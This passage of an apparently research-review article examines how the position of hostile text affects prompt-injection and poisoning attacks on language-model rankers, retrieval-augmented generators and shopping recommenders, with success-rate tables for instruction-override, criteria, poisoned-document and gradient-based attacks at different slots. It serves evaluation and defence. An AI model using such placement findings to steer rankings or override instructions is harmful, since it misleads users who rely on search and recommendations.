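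In all 21 comparisons, the ranked order did better than the shuffled one, whereas Cuconasu and colleagues usually found the opposite. The prompts may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues put the question before the passages, so the top-ranked passage comes right after it, while Cuconasu and colleagues put the question last. Most of the seven versions had also received extra training, which could have taught them to rely on the first passage.

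Multiple-choice tests also show that position bias can nearly disappear on average while individual answers remain about as unstable. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared two ways of prompting a Llama model. The variation in recall between option positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81, but the flip rate, a measure of how often reordering the options changes the answer, was about 55% with one prompting method and 53% with the other.

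### The effect on one chosen document

Average accuracy combines questions where a favoured slot helps a relevant passage with questions where it helps a distractor. A test of hostile text measures the effect of one harmful document, so a better slot for that document never improves the answer. In the invented example, the hard distractor lowers accuracy by 8 points more in the favoured slot on the questions where it appears. If every test case contains such a passage, average accuracy also falls by 8 points more.

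In the constructed lists, Qwen's accuracy was 76.7% with the relevant passage in slot 5 and the hard distractor in slot 3. Exchanging the two lowered it to 71.6%, a drop of 5.1 points. Without a hard distractor, moving the relevant passage from slot 5 to slot 3 lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. The exchange did more damage because it also put the distractor in the better slot.

A document can also affect an answer in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) estimated how much the document in each slot affected the political or gender bias of the output. The effect varied by slot and model, and each slot's effect shrank as the list grew from two documents to five.

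Position may affect hostile text differently from hard distractors, which aren't written to manipulate a model. But the effect of position won't average out across slots in a deployed pipeline, because a document's rank for a given query decides its slot. If that slot is favoured, a hostile document there has the advantage every time a user enters the query, even if the average effect of position over all queries is zero.

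## Does the location of hostile text change its effect?

Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Blind Spot*, concluded that hostile text works wherever it appears in a passage. They tested two instruction overrides on language-model rankers. The task attack replaces ranking with another task, and the criteria attack changes what counts as relevant. Their main experiments put the text at the end of a passage. A real system might cut off the end of a long passage, so they also tried the criteria attack at the beginning. The table gives the criteria attack's success rates, in percent, on the 2019 web queries.

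| Model | Pairwise, end | Pairwise, beginning | Listwise, end | Listwise, beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 98.17 | 99.95 | 92.98 | 91.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.09 | 58.79 | 97.60 | 94.24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.58 | 97.02 | 96.45 | 98.49 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.00 | 70.09 | 97.61 | 99.65 |

Seven of the eight rates changed by less than 6 points, but the pairwise rate for Qwen3-32B fell by 36 points, far too much to be chance with 4,096 pairs. Qian and colleagues called the weakness "position-agnostic", but they left setwise ranking out of this test, and a later study found the clearest differences there.

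### Front and back in three formats

In that later ranker study, Yin and colleagues repeated the experiments with both attacks, all three formats and more models. They ran 4,096 cases for each combination of model, format, attack and dataset. In each case, the model first compared two passages, or four in the setwise and listwise formats, without any hostile text. The researchers then picked a passage that the model had not ranked first, added the hostile text at its front or back, and ran the model again. The passages average only 56 words, so the two locations are usually a few dozen words apart.

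The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Format | Task attack, back | Task attack, front | Criteria attack, back | Criteria attack, front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Pairwise | 99.6 | 99.1 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Setwise | 73.0 | 55.6 | 70.6 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Pairwise | 61.2 | 67.3 | 38.2 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Setwise | 56.0 | 27.0 | 39.0 | 31.8 |
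| Qwen3-32B | Pairwise | 95.9 | 87.8 | 95.4 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Setwise | 90.0 | 85.8 | 96.3 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Pairwise | 90.1 | 94.0 | 83.7 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Setwise | 94.1 | 96.9 | 83.9 | 95.6 |

In pairwise ranking, location made little difference for most models. Yin and colleagues suggest that this is because hostile text has less competition when the prompt contains only two passages. A ceiling effect explains some of the similarity, since an attack that succeeds 99% of the time at both locations leaves little room for a difference. But it can't explain all of it, because the criteria attack on Qwen3-0.6B succeeded in 75.3% of pairs from the back and 74.6% from the front.

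Qwen3-32B is again the exception. Its rate for the criteria attack fell from 95.36% to 57.91% when the hostile text moved to the front, and both figures are within one percentage point of what Qian and colleagues reported. This agreement makes it very unlikely that the drop is due to chance, but both teams used the same code and hostile text, so the drop could still be specific to that wording.

In setwise ranking, hostile text usually worked better at the back than at the front. The advantage was typically about 20 points for the criteria attack on Qwen3 models and 10 to 20 points for the task attack on Gemma-3 models, but individual models varied a lot. The task attack on Gemma-3-4B did 29 points better at the back, while the criteria attack on Qwen3-32B did 3 points better at the front.

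For Gemma-3-4B, the better location also depended on the ranking format. Both attacks worked better from the front when the model ranked pairs and from the back when it ranked sets of four. A tester therefore can't find the better location in one format and assume that it holds in the others.

Listwise results fell between the other two. The criteria attack on Gemma-3-4B put its passage first in 29.8% of lists when the hostile text was at the back and 12.7% when it was at the front. For Qwen3-32B, the two rates differed by less than a percentage point. The listwise task attack is harder to compare across studies. Its original version had an error that caused invalid outputs, so Yin and colleagues corrected the attack and left it out of most of their comparisons.

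### A model that reverses the direction

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Placing the hostile text at the front worked better on this model in all six combinations of attack and format, by 3 to 13 points.

Yin and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-32B, a conventional model of similar size. The average success rates were 84.8% and 83.6%, and they concluded that the mixture-of-experts design gives no protection. The averages support that conclusion, but the models differed widely at individual locations. For the criteria attack in pairwise ranking, Qwen3-30B-A3B was 12 points less vulnerable than Qwen3-32B when the text was at the back and 39 points more vulnerable when it was at the front. A test at only one of these locations would have made one model look clearly safer, and which one would have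 depended on the location chosen.

The study tested only one mixture-of-experts model, so the reversal may have nothing to do with the architecture and could instead come from differences in the two models' training.

### Damage to a full ranking

Yin and colleagues also measured how much the attacks lowered nDCG@10. BM25 supplied a hundred candidates for each query, and the model reranked them by heapsort, four passages at a time. This time, the researchers added the hostile text to every candidate that human assessors had judged irrelevant. The table gives nDCG@10 on the 2019 web queries, where BM25 alone scored 0.506.

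| Model | No attack | Task attack, back | Task attack, front | Criteria attack, back | Criteria attack, front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.695 | 0.162 | 0.517 | 0.134 | 0.326 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.297 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.716 | 0.160 | 0.401 | 0.185 | 0.233 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.737 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.211 | 0.096 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.699 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

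LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 0.5167 with the task attack at the front, still slightly better than BM25. With the same text at the back, it scored 0.1619, less than a third of BM25's score. Someone who tested only the front might conclude that the attack cancels the benefit of reranking, when it can make results far worse than no reranking.

Hostile text did more damage on average at the back than at the front for 14 of the 15 models. The average gap was 0.111 across those 14 and 0.100 across all 15. The gap was about twice as large for the task attack (0.133) as for the criteria attack (0.067). The exception was Qwen3-30B-A3B, for which the criteria attack did more damage at the front, but the task attack still did slightly more at the back.

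The pattern is slightly less uniform than the count of 14 suggests. The count includes Gemma-3-1B, which scored 0.233 without any attack because it failed to produce valid output. Its front and back scores differed by only 0.004. The count also includes two Flan-T5 models that the attacks hardly affected.

A small difference in success rate can go with a large difference in ranking quality. For the task attack on Qwen3-32B in setwise ranking, the success rates with hostile text at the back and front were 4 points apart, but nDCG@10 was 0.160 at the back and 0.401 at the front. The number of attacked passages may explain this. The success test put hostile text in one passage out of four, while in the ranking test several passages in the same set could carry it. When several do, the text no longer singles out one passage, so the model has to choose between them in some other way, and location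 might affect that choice differently.

The ranking test also assumes an attacker who knows which candidates are irrelevant and can edit all of them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that few attackers could do both. The scores are therefore poor estimates of the damage from one hostile page, and the effect of location might be smaller or larger when only one page is attacked.

### Encoder-decoder models

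The attacks had little effect on the older Flan-T5 models, whose encoders read the input in both directions. In pairwise and setwise ranking, the average success rate was 3.2% for Flan-T5-Large and 3.3% for Flan-T5-XL. Without an attack, Flan-T5-XL ranked about as well as LLaMA-3.1-8B, so weak ranking ability doesn't explain the low success rates.

Attacks on both Flan-T5 models also had a success rate of exactly 0% in listwise ranking, because the models failed to write a valid ranked list with or without hostile text. These zeros therefore aren't evidence of robustness. Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to the prompt format and leave the zeros out of the averages.

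Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions reduces recency bias. The two models were much harder to manipulate, but attacks on them still succeeded more often with the hostile text at the back than at the front in all eight valid comparisons. With the task attack in setwise ranking, the success rate against Flan-T5-Large was 7.29% from the back and 0.08% from the front.

Some of these few successes may not come from the hostile instructions. The design compares each attack with a clean run, so it can't distinguish a model following the instruction from a change that any added text would cause. A control run with harmless text of the same length would measure the effect of added text. This control would matter most for models with low success rates, where a few accidental changes could make up much of the total.

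### Irrelevant and promotional text

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, studied added text that contains no instructions. In one test, they put a random sentence into a highly relevant passage to see whether the passage would still rank near the top. In another, they used an old form of search spam, adding the user's query to an unrelated passage. They placed the added text at the beginning, middle or end of the passage.

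The table gives results for four pointwise rerankers, which score each passage separately, so a passage's slot among the candidates does not affect its score. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the altered passage ranked in the top five of a hundred.

| Reranker | Random sentence, beginning | Middle | End | Query, beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 62.5 | 84.1 | 92.6 | 36.9 | 21.2 | 15.1 |
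| MonoT5-base | 57.3 | 84.7 | 96.9 | 26.6 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| MonoT5-large | 42.1 | 77.1 | 88.0 | 25.6 | 14.6 | 1.9 |
| RankT5-base | 74.4 | 85.4 | 97.3 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 12.6 |

Greater weight on early text would explain both halves of the table for the first three models. A random sentence would then lower a passage's score most at the beginning, and the query would raise it most there. RankT5-base fits this explanation only for the random sentence.

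MonoT5 and RankT5 also have encoders that read in both directions, so that kind of reading clearly doesn't make location irrelevant.

These differences seem to conflict with the results of Zeng and colleagues, who found that full-interaction rerankers handled answers about equally well anywhere in a passage. But Zeng and colleagues measured overall ranking quality on unchanged passages. In this test, an altered passage competes with the best passages for the query, so a small drop in score can push it out of the top five. The studies also used different models, which may explain some of the difference.

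Tamber and Lin also tested language models as relevance judges, which grade a passage from 0 to 3. GPT-4o gave a perfect 3 in 53.2% of cases when a random sentence was at the beginning, and in 30.6% when it was at the end. This is the opposite of the rerankers' pattern and would fit a model that gives more weight to the end of a passage, as many decoders in the ranker study seem to do with hostile instructions.

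But the difference depends on what counts as a success. When Tamber and Lin counted grades of 2 and above, the success rates against GPT-4o were 97.9% and 96.1%. By the same measure, a sentence in the middle succeeded most often against the other judge, Llama-3.1-8B, at 70.8% compared with about 60% at either end.

In *Exploiting Positional Bias for Query-Agnostic Generative Content in Search*, Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly (2024) studied a related case, advertising, with earlier neural ranking models. An advert usually lowers a passage's rank because it is irrelevant to the query. According to Tamber and Lin's summary, the rank fell less when the advert came later in the passage.

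The advert's location also affected how much its wording mattered. Parry and colleagues compared a fixed advert with one that a language model had adapted to the passage's subject. With BM25, the adapted wording reduced the average shift in rank from 17.0 to 10.5. With Contriever, which compares vectors, changes in rank depended much more on location than on wording. When the advert came before the passage or its most important part, adapting the wording made little difference to Contriever or to ColBERT, another vector-based model.

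Irrelevant text and hostile instructions need separate location tests. An attacker who adds irrelevant text usually wants it to have little influence on the ranking, while a hostile instruction works only if the model acts on it. Placing text where it has little influence therefore helps an attacker who adds irrelevant text but makes a hostile instruction less likely to work.

### Moving the whole document

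In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) moved a hostile document to a different position. The paper is mainly about a defence that compares retrieved documents with one another, but it also analyses PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants a document containing a false answer. The generator received five documents, one of them poisoned, and the attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared in the output.

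The retriever normally ranked the poisoned document most similar to the question. In the slot test, Zheng and colleagues instead put it in the middle of the five documents. They tested two versions of it, one that included the user's question to help with retrieval and one that didn't. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the two versions.

| Dataset | Retrieved position | Middle | Change |
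|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.5 | 61.0 | −1.5 |
| Natural Questions | 58.5 | 52.5 | −6.0 |
| MS MARCO | 49.5 | 35.5 | −14.0 |
| Average | 56.8 | 49.7 | −7.2 |

Zheng and colleagues report an average drop of 10%. The average drop is 7.2 points, or about 13% of the original rate, when both versions are included. Most of the drop comes from MS MARCO. The change on HotpotQA could easily be chance, because they used only 100 questions from each dataset.

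They compare the result to the lost-in-the-middle effect. The comparison is plausible, and Cuconasu and colleagues found a similar pattern for ordinary distractors in constructed lists. But the lost-in-the-middle effect is a U-shaped curve, high at both ends, and this test didn't put the poisoned document last, so a model that simply favoured early documents would give the same result.

As in the boots example, part of the effect may also come from the clean document that moves into the old slot, especially if that document contains the right answer.

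Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues separates the effect of reordering documents from that of removing them. Their defence normally reranks ten documents and keeps the best five, which often removes the poisoned one. When they retrieved just five documents and kept them all, the defence could only change the order. The attack's success rate on MS MARCO still fell by 17%, and the share of exactly correct answers rose by 9%. Retrieving extra documents, so that the defence could drop some, reduced the success rate further, from 21% to 10%. Part of the benefit of a reranking defence can therefore come from moving hostile documents to positions where they influence the generator less, even though they remain in its input.

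Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of a document's slot only for documents with false answers. The results on position within passages suggest that slot may affect instruction attacks differently. In the same study, an instruction attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo without a defence succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases, which would leave little room for other slots to outperform the middle one.

The effect of the hostile text's location within a passage may also depend on that passage's slot in the prompt. The success rates in the ranker study are averages over the slots of the attacked passage. When that passage came last, text at its back was also near the end of the whole prompt, so the advantage of back placement could come from those cases or from every slot equally. Reporting front and back success rates separately for each slot would show which is true.

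## How can testing at one position mislead about robustness?

Most tests of attacks on language-model recommenders replace one document in the list given to the model with an attacked version, leave the rest of the list unchanged, and check whether the model now recommends that document. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), a paper on making web pages more visible in generated answers, still describes using a fixed list as the standard way to compare such methods.

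Keeping the list of retrieved documents fixed separates the effect of an edit from changes in retrieval. But it also fixes the document's position and assumes the retriever would still find the document after the edit. Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that these tests measure an effect conditional on retrieval. If an edit persuades the generator but makes the page harder to retrieve, its total effect can have the opposite sign.

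The pipeline study by Yin and colleagues measures how much these assumptions matter. It includes both an end-to-end test and a swap test, and its published rates show several ways a test at one position can mislead.

### Seven attacks, with and without retrieval

Yin and colleagues tested one instruction-override attack (IOA), three attacks that another language model refines (CORE-Review, CORE-Reason and TAP) and three gradient-based attacks (SRP, RAF and STS). They optimised the gradient-based attacks against Qwen3-8B, the model used in the pipeline, which gave those attacks the best possible conditions.

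For each retriever, they drew 200 queries from the 1,294 in the Amazon data with at least 40 labelled products. They first ran the pipeline without an attack, then attacked the product the reranker had ranked sixth or tenth. Sixth place is the first that doesn't reach the generator, and tenth is the last in the reranker's list. With two retrievers and two starting places, each attack had 800 cases.

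In the frozen-context test, the attacked product kept its assigned slot in a fixed list of ten, and only the reranker and generator ran. In the end-to-end test, Yin and colleagues put the edited listing back into the collection, indexed it again and ran the retriever, reranker and generator. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the generator recommended the attacked product. Each figure is the average of the published rates for the two retrievers.

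| Attack | Tenth place, frozen | Tenth place, end-to-end | Sixth place, frozen | Sixth place, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOA | 43.5 | 14.8 | 45.3 | 29.0 |
| CORE-Review | 55.0 | 46.8 | 58.0 | 66.3 |
| CORE-Reason | 49.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 69.5 |
| TAP | 56.8 | 40.3 | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| SRP | 2.3 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| RAF | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| STS | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 30.0 | 22.7 | 32.8 | 33.1 |

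Yin and colleagues conclude that frozen tests substantially overstate the danger. This is right on average for products that started in tenth place, where IOA lost two-thirds of its success. For products that started in sixth place, the average hardly changed. CORE-Review lost about 8 points end-to-end for products that started in tenth place but gained about 8 for those that started in sixth.

The study reports the tenth-place results in its main text and the sixth-place results in an appendix. Someone who tested only sixth place would probably have concluded that frozen tests are about right on average, although they overrate IOA and underrate CORE.

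The gradient-based attacks rarely succeeded in either test. Even with a guaranteed place in the reranker's list, they succeeded in less than 6% of cases on average, so retrieval can't be the main reason for their low end-to-end rates.

Retrieval kept 88.5% of the attacked products that started in sixth place, but only 79.9% of those that started in tenth. The cutoff is probably one reason, because only ten products go to the reranker and a product near the bottom has less room to fall before it drops out. Some of the loss from tenth place may therefore come from the choice of starting place and cutoff.

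*SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also used a retriever, a reranker and a generator, and tested harmless edits to web pages in a collection of 171,003 documents. The edited pages had already reached the generator, so they could drop out of its documents but couldn't newly enter them. The products in the study by Yin and colleagues started outside the generator's five, so they could only enter.

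According to Martinez, rewriting the body text in *SAGEO Arena* reduced pages' presence in the retriever's top twenty by about 9% and in the reranked top ten by 16%, and reduced their citations by 6%. These losses are further evidence that an edit that helps with the generator can hurt in search. But an edit that moved pages up and down at random would also cause losses in this design, because every page started inside the cutoffs and could drop out but not enter.

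### How retrieval changes the slot

An end-to-end success needs the product to get through every stage, so its probability is a product of three shares:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(in top five, if retrieved) × P(recommended, if in top five)

For IOA with the BM25 retriever and products from tenth place, the published rates give

frozen: 100% × 65.0% × 63.1% = 41.0%

end-to-end: 50.5% × 30.7% × 77.4% = 12.0%

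Retrieval removed about half of the attacked products. If nothing else had changed, the success rate would have fallen to 20.7%. It fell to 12.0% because the reranker also put only 30.7% of the remaining products in the top five, instead of 65.0%. The generator recommended products in the top five slightly more often than in the frozen test.

A change of slot may explain the reranker's part in this. The frozen test always put these products in slot 10 of the reranker's input. In the end-to-end test, the retriever chose the slot, so surviving products could enter anywhere from 1 to 10. In the swap test below, IOA worked much better on this reranker from slot 10 than from slot 6, so moving products out of slot 10 could weaken IOA considerably.

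The half of the products that survived retrieval was not a random sample. Those products may have matched the query better, had shorter listings, or faced different competitors. Yin and colleagues report each product's rank after reranking but not its slot before reranking, so their figures can't separate the effect of the new slot from that of this selection. A tester could separate the two by taking the list from the end-to-end run and moving the attacked product back to slot 10.

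Retrieval can also help an attack, as it did with CORE-Reason. Its edits contain the user's query several times, and the retrievers rank products higher for that overlap. With the dense retriever, 98.5% of its products from tenth place survived retrieval, and the reranker put 73.6% of those in the top five, compared with 65.0% in the frozen test. The final success rate rose from 54.5% to 59.0%.

This is a little surprising if the reranker prefers late slots, because a product that rises in retrieval enters the reranker's list earlier. The first few slots may also be favourable, or the edited listing may have displaced a strong competitor. We can't tell whether either explanation is right without knowing which slots the products occupied.

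### Swapping slots 6 and 10

Different products held sixth and tenth place, so comparing their results mixes the effect of the slot with differences between the products. Yin and colleagues therefore tested each attacked product in both slots by swapping it with the clean product in the other slot and leaving the other eight products in place.

They ran this swap separately for each stage. For the reranker, they counted how often the attacked product finished in the top three. For the generator, they skipped reranking, put all ten products in the prompt and counted how often the attacked product was among the three recommendations. The table gives the percentages for the four stronger attacks, averaged over the two retrievers. Each row covers 400 cases.

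| Attack | Products originally in | Reranker, slot 6 | Reranker, slot 10 | Generator, slot 6 | Generator, slot 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOA | Sixth place | 49.2 | 83.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| IOA | Tenth place | 31.2 | 66.2 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| CORE-Review | Sixth place | 55.0 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 50.8 |
| CORE-Review | Tenth place | 43.5 | 61.5 | 40.2 | 30.2 |
| CORE-Reason | Sixth place | 54.8 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
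| CORE-Reason | Tenth place | 42.8 | 58.8 | 39.2 | 30.5 |
| TAP | Sixth place | 48.0 | 76.8 | 82.2 | 71.2 |
| TAP | Tenth place | 40.0 | 57.8 | 86.5 | 77.5 |

Moving an attacked product from slot 6 to slot 10 made the reranker more likely to promote it but the generator less likely to recommend it. For IOA on products that started in sixth place, the reranker's promotion rate rose from 49.2% to 83.8%, while the generator's recommendation rate fell from 27.2% to 21.5%.

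Yin and colleagues don't report significance tests for the swap, but the success rates limit the possible results. In the formula z = (b − c)/√(b + c) from the retrieval experiments, b and c are now the numbers of cases in which the attack succeeds only in one slot and only in the other. At the reranker, IOA succeeded in 138 more cases from slot 10. Even if the swap had changed the outcome in all 400 cases, z would be 6.9, far above the usual threshold of 1.96.

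The drop for IOA at the generator is much less certain. It is 23 cases for products from sixth place (z between 1.6 and 4.8, depending on how many individual outcomes changed) and 8 cases for products from tenth place (z between 0.8 and 2.8). CORE-Review is better evidence for the generator's preference, since its drop of 56 cases for sixth-place products gives a z of at least 3.0. These calculations treat all 400 cases as independent, which isn't quite true because 55 queries were in both retrievers' samples.

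Yin and colleagues overstate their results for the gradient-based attacks. They write that the reranker's rate rose in every row, but with SRP, products from tenth place reached the top three in 2.8% of cases from either slot. With RAF, the rate for such products rose by 0.2 points, or one case. These attacks put products in the top three in at most 6.0% of cases, so they add little evidence about the reranker's preference. The generator's rate did fall in all fourteen rows.

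### The stronger attack depends on the slot

A tester who put every attacked product from sixth place in slot 6 of the reranker's input would find CORE-Review stronger than IOA, by 55.0% to 49.2%. With the same products in slot 10, IOA would be stronger, by 83.8% to 74.2%. In fact, the whole order changes:

- In slot 6, the order is CORE-Review, CORE-Reason, IOA, TAP.
- In slot 10, it is IOA, TAP, CORE-Review, CORE-Reason.

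The 5.8-point gap in slot 6 could be due to chance, but the reversal probably isn't, because it also occurred with the products from tenth place. For those products, IOA was the weakest of the four attacks in slot 6 and the strongest in slot 10. In both groups, IOA gained about 35 points from the move from slot 6 to slot 10, while CORE-Review gained 18 or 19.

IOA may gain more because its hostile text goes at the end of the listing. In slot 10, that puts it near the end of the prompt, just before the final request to rank the products. The ranker study, by an overlapping team, found that hostile text usually worked better at the back of a passage than at the front. But the pipeline study didn't vary the text's location within the listing, so this explanation is still a guess.

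For products from sixth place, the mean rate across the two slots is 66.5% for IOA and 64.6% for CORE-Review. This 1.9-point difference is much smaller than the gap in either slot. For products from tenth place, CORE-Review has the higher mean, at 52.5% compared with 48.7% for IOA. These means are calculated from the published rates, and they don't support a claim that either attack is generally stronger on this reranker.

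Published results for an attack can have the same problem if its developers always tested it in one slot. Martinez notes that in the paper that introduced CORE, the target was always last in a list of ten. In the pipeline study, CORE worked much better in that slot than in slot 6 against the reranker, but clearly worse against the generator. CORE's original success rates might therefore overestimate or underestimate its success in other slots, depending on whether the tested models were more like the reranker or the generator.

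Not all earlier work fixed the slot. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which introduced RAF, tested it with the products in random order.

### Different products in different slots

A tester might also compare attacked products in slot 6 with other attacked products in slot 10. This requires no swapping, since ordinary test results already contain both. But the products a reranker places tenth are usually weaker candidates than those it places sixth, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with the effect of the candidate's strength.

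With IOA, 49.2% of the sixth-place products reached the reranker's top three from slot 6, and 66.2% of the tenth-place products did so from slot 10. The difference is 17.0 points. When each product moved between the slots, the difference was 34.5 points for one group and 35.0 for the other. The comparison between groups therefore misses half of the effect:

66.2 − 49.2 = (66.2 − 31.2) + (31.2 − 49.2) = 35.0 − 18.0 = 17.0

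The first bracket is the effect of moving the tenth-place products from slot 6 to slot 10. The second bracket is the difference between the two groups of products when both are in slot 6, where the tenth-place products did 18 points worse.

The table shows the same calculation for the other attacks and for the generator. Each figure is the rate in slot 10 minus the rate in slot 6, in percentage points. The columns for different products are calculated from the published rates. The other two columns give the published change, first for sixth-place products and then for tenth-place products.

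| Attack | Reranker, different products | Reranker, same products | Generator, different products | Generator, same products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOA | +17.0 | +34.5, +35.0 | −16.2 | −5.8, −2.0 |
| CORE-Review | +6.5 | +19.2, +18.0 | −34.6 | −14.0, −10.0 |
| CORE-Reason | +4.0 | +16.8, +16.0 | −31.5 | −11.8, −8.8 |
| TAP | +9.8 | +28.8, +17.8 | −4.7 | −11.0, −9.0 |

The wrong comparison makes the effect of the slot look too small at the reranker. At the generator, it makes the effect look about two to eight times too large for IOA and CORE, because there the weaker products and the worse slot change the rate in the same direction. TAP is an exception, since it did slightly better at the generator with the tenth-place products in both slots.

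The swap changed the IOA attack's result at the reranker by about 35 points. In the study's frozen-context results, however, IOA's final success rate was 45.3% for sixth-place products and 43.5% for tenth-place products. A reader who saw only these final rates could wrongly conclude that the slot hardly matters.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between models. Yin and colleagues used only Qwen3-8B partly because another reranker would put different products in sixth and tenth place. If attacks on the other reranker succeeded 10 percentage points less often, that model might be more robust, or its tenth-place products might be less suitable for the query. Attacking the same products in the same slots on both models would avoid this problem, but the slots would no longer match each model's own ranking.

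The swap also moves a competitor, as in the boots example. If the reranker prefers slot 10 for clean products as well, part of IOA's gain comes from the competitor's worse position. Because the list has ten products, moving one competitor probably explains only a small part of the 35-point change, but the study has no run that measures this.

### Opposite preferences in the same pipeline

Testing only the reranker would make slot 10 look like the dangerous one, while testing only the generator would make slot 10 look safer than slot 6. Both stages used the same Qwen3-8B weights, so the difference must come from the task and the prompt. The reranker received each product in a separate message and had to rank all ten. The generator received one list and had to recommend three products.

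Yin and colleagues relate the reranker's preference to the lost-in-the-middle effect and the generator's to some recommenders' known preference for the first items. In a list of ten, a U-shaped curve would favour slot 10, at the end, over slot 6, near the middle. This matches the reranker's preference but not the generator's.

The two stages also have different measures. The reranker is measured by whether an item places in its top three, and the generator by whether it mentions the item among its three recommendations, so subtracting one change from the other does not give the net effect of position. The reranker's measure also uses a different cutoff from the pipeline, which passes the top five to the generator.

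A reranker's preference for late slots and a generator's preference for early ones can both help the same product, because its slot changes between stages. Suppose an attacked product enters the reranker in slot 10, and the reranker's preference for that slot helps it reach second place. The product then enters the generator in slot 2, where it benefits again if the generator prefers early slots.

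Another experiment by Yin and colleagues supports this. They gave the generator the same ten products before and after reranking, with the attacked product starting in slot 10. Reranking moved the products attacked with IOA, CORE or TAP to an average position of about 3.25. The generator's recommendation rate for them then rose by an average of 25.5 points, although only the order had changed. The swap between slots 6 and 10 changed the rate for these attacks by 2 to 14 points, so it shows only part of the effect of order.

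Passing only the first five products to the generator reduced success again, by an average of 4.6 points across all seven attacks. TAP's success fell by 17.0 points because the reranker often left its products in places 6 to 10. Testing the generator alone would not have shown this weakness, since TAP was the most successful attack at that stage in every row of the swap test.

The cut to five products also limits what we can conclude from the generator's swap results, because the generator's prompt has no slot 6 or slot 10 in the normal pipeline. The swap shows that the generator's response to an attack depends on position, but it doesn't test the slots that an attacked product would occupy in use.

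Differences between slots can also be larger than the effect of the edits being tested. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested harmless edits to product descriptions, using 500 queries from the same Amazon data with ten products each. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, the best edit raised a product by 0.36 places on average in the order of citations, while moving an unedited product to the best slot in the prompt raised it by 2.77 places.

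The comparison somewhat favors position over wording, because it moves a product from a random slot to the best one. Puerto and colleagues also didn't test hostile edits, which are usually stronger than harmless ones. But if an edit changes a product's slot as well as its text, a tester could easily mistake the effect of the slot for an effect of the wording.

### Other slots, models and attacks

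Testing only two slots can miss how results change between or outside them. *Ranked by Position*, which moved the same film through every slot of a recommender's input, found that irrelevant films did best in the early-middle slots and worse in the first and last ones. Testing only a middle slot and the last would show the decline towards the end but miss the poor result at the start. Results for the reranker in the pipeline study may also rise and then fall somewhere between slots 1 and 5, where Yin and colleagues didn't test it.

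Results for one model may not apply to others. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) tested several models on lists of five hotels. On average, models recommended a hotel 2.1 points less often in slot 2 than in slot 1, and 3.7 points less often in slot 5. Most models showed almost no effect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. The listings contained no hostile text, but the results show that an average over models can hide one with a strong position bias. A test of a single model may happen to use one with a strong bias or one with almost none.

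The success of some attacks doesn't depend much on position. *DenialRAG* (2026) put a passage with a false answer in each of five positions and found no consistent rise or fall in success from first to last. The passage also argues against the correct answer, and the paper suggests that it works in any position because it needs no support from the other passages. By contrast, the planted documents that Zheng and colleagues tested succeeded less often, on average, in the middle of the list.

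All the products in the pipeline study came from one shop, and the listings contained only titles and bullet points. Real shopping assistants may also use ratings, reviews and sales figures, which an attacker can't change as easily. Yin and colleagues suggest their rates may be too high for such systems. The size of the slot effect could also change, since a model with more information about each product might rely less on where the product appears.

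Comparisons between defences can also depend on the slot. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) tested the same hostile document in slots 1, 25 and 50 of a fifty-document list. Its own defence gives less weight to documents that the search engine ranked lower. On one question set, that defence's accuracy with Mistral-7B rose from about 48% to 67% as the hostile document moved from the first slot to the last, while the accuracy of most other defences fell. Testing only slot 50 would therefore show this defence at its best and miss how it performs when an attacker gets a page to the top of the search results.

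By contrast, *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that its defence performed robustly whether the hostile document came last, first or in a random slot. The main experiments always placed the document last, next to the question. The researchers then repeated the test on Natural Questions with the other two placements.

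## How should an evaluation average over positions?

An attack tested in several slots has several success rates, and the best way to combine them depends on the question. Let pₛ be the success rate with the hostile document in slot s of a list with k slots. A tester may want to estimate:

- the uniform mean, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k, which gives every slot equal weight
- the mean weighted by use, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ, where wₛ is the share of hostile documents that enter slot s in the deployed system
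- the worst slot, which for an attack is the largest pₛ
- the spread, the largest pₛ minus the smallest

In the invented example below, 70% of hostile documents enter slot 1 and 10% enter each of the other three slots. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower is safer.

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Uniform mean | Weighted by use | Worst slot | Spread |
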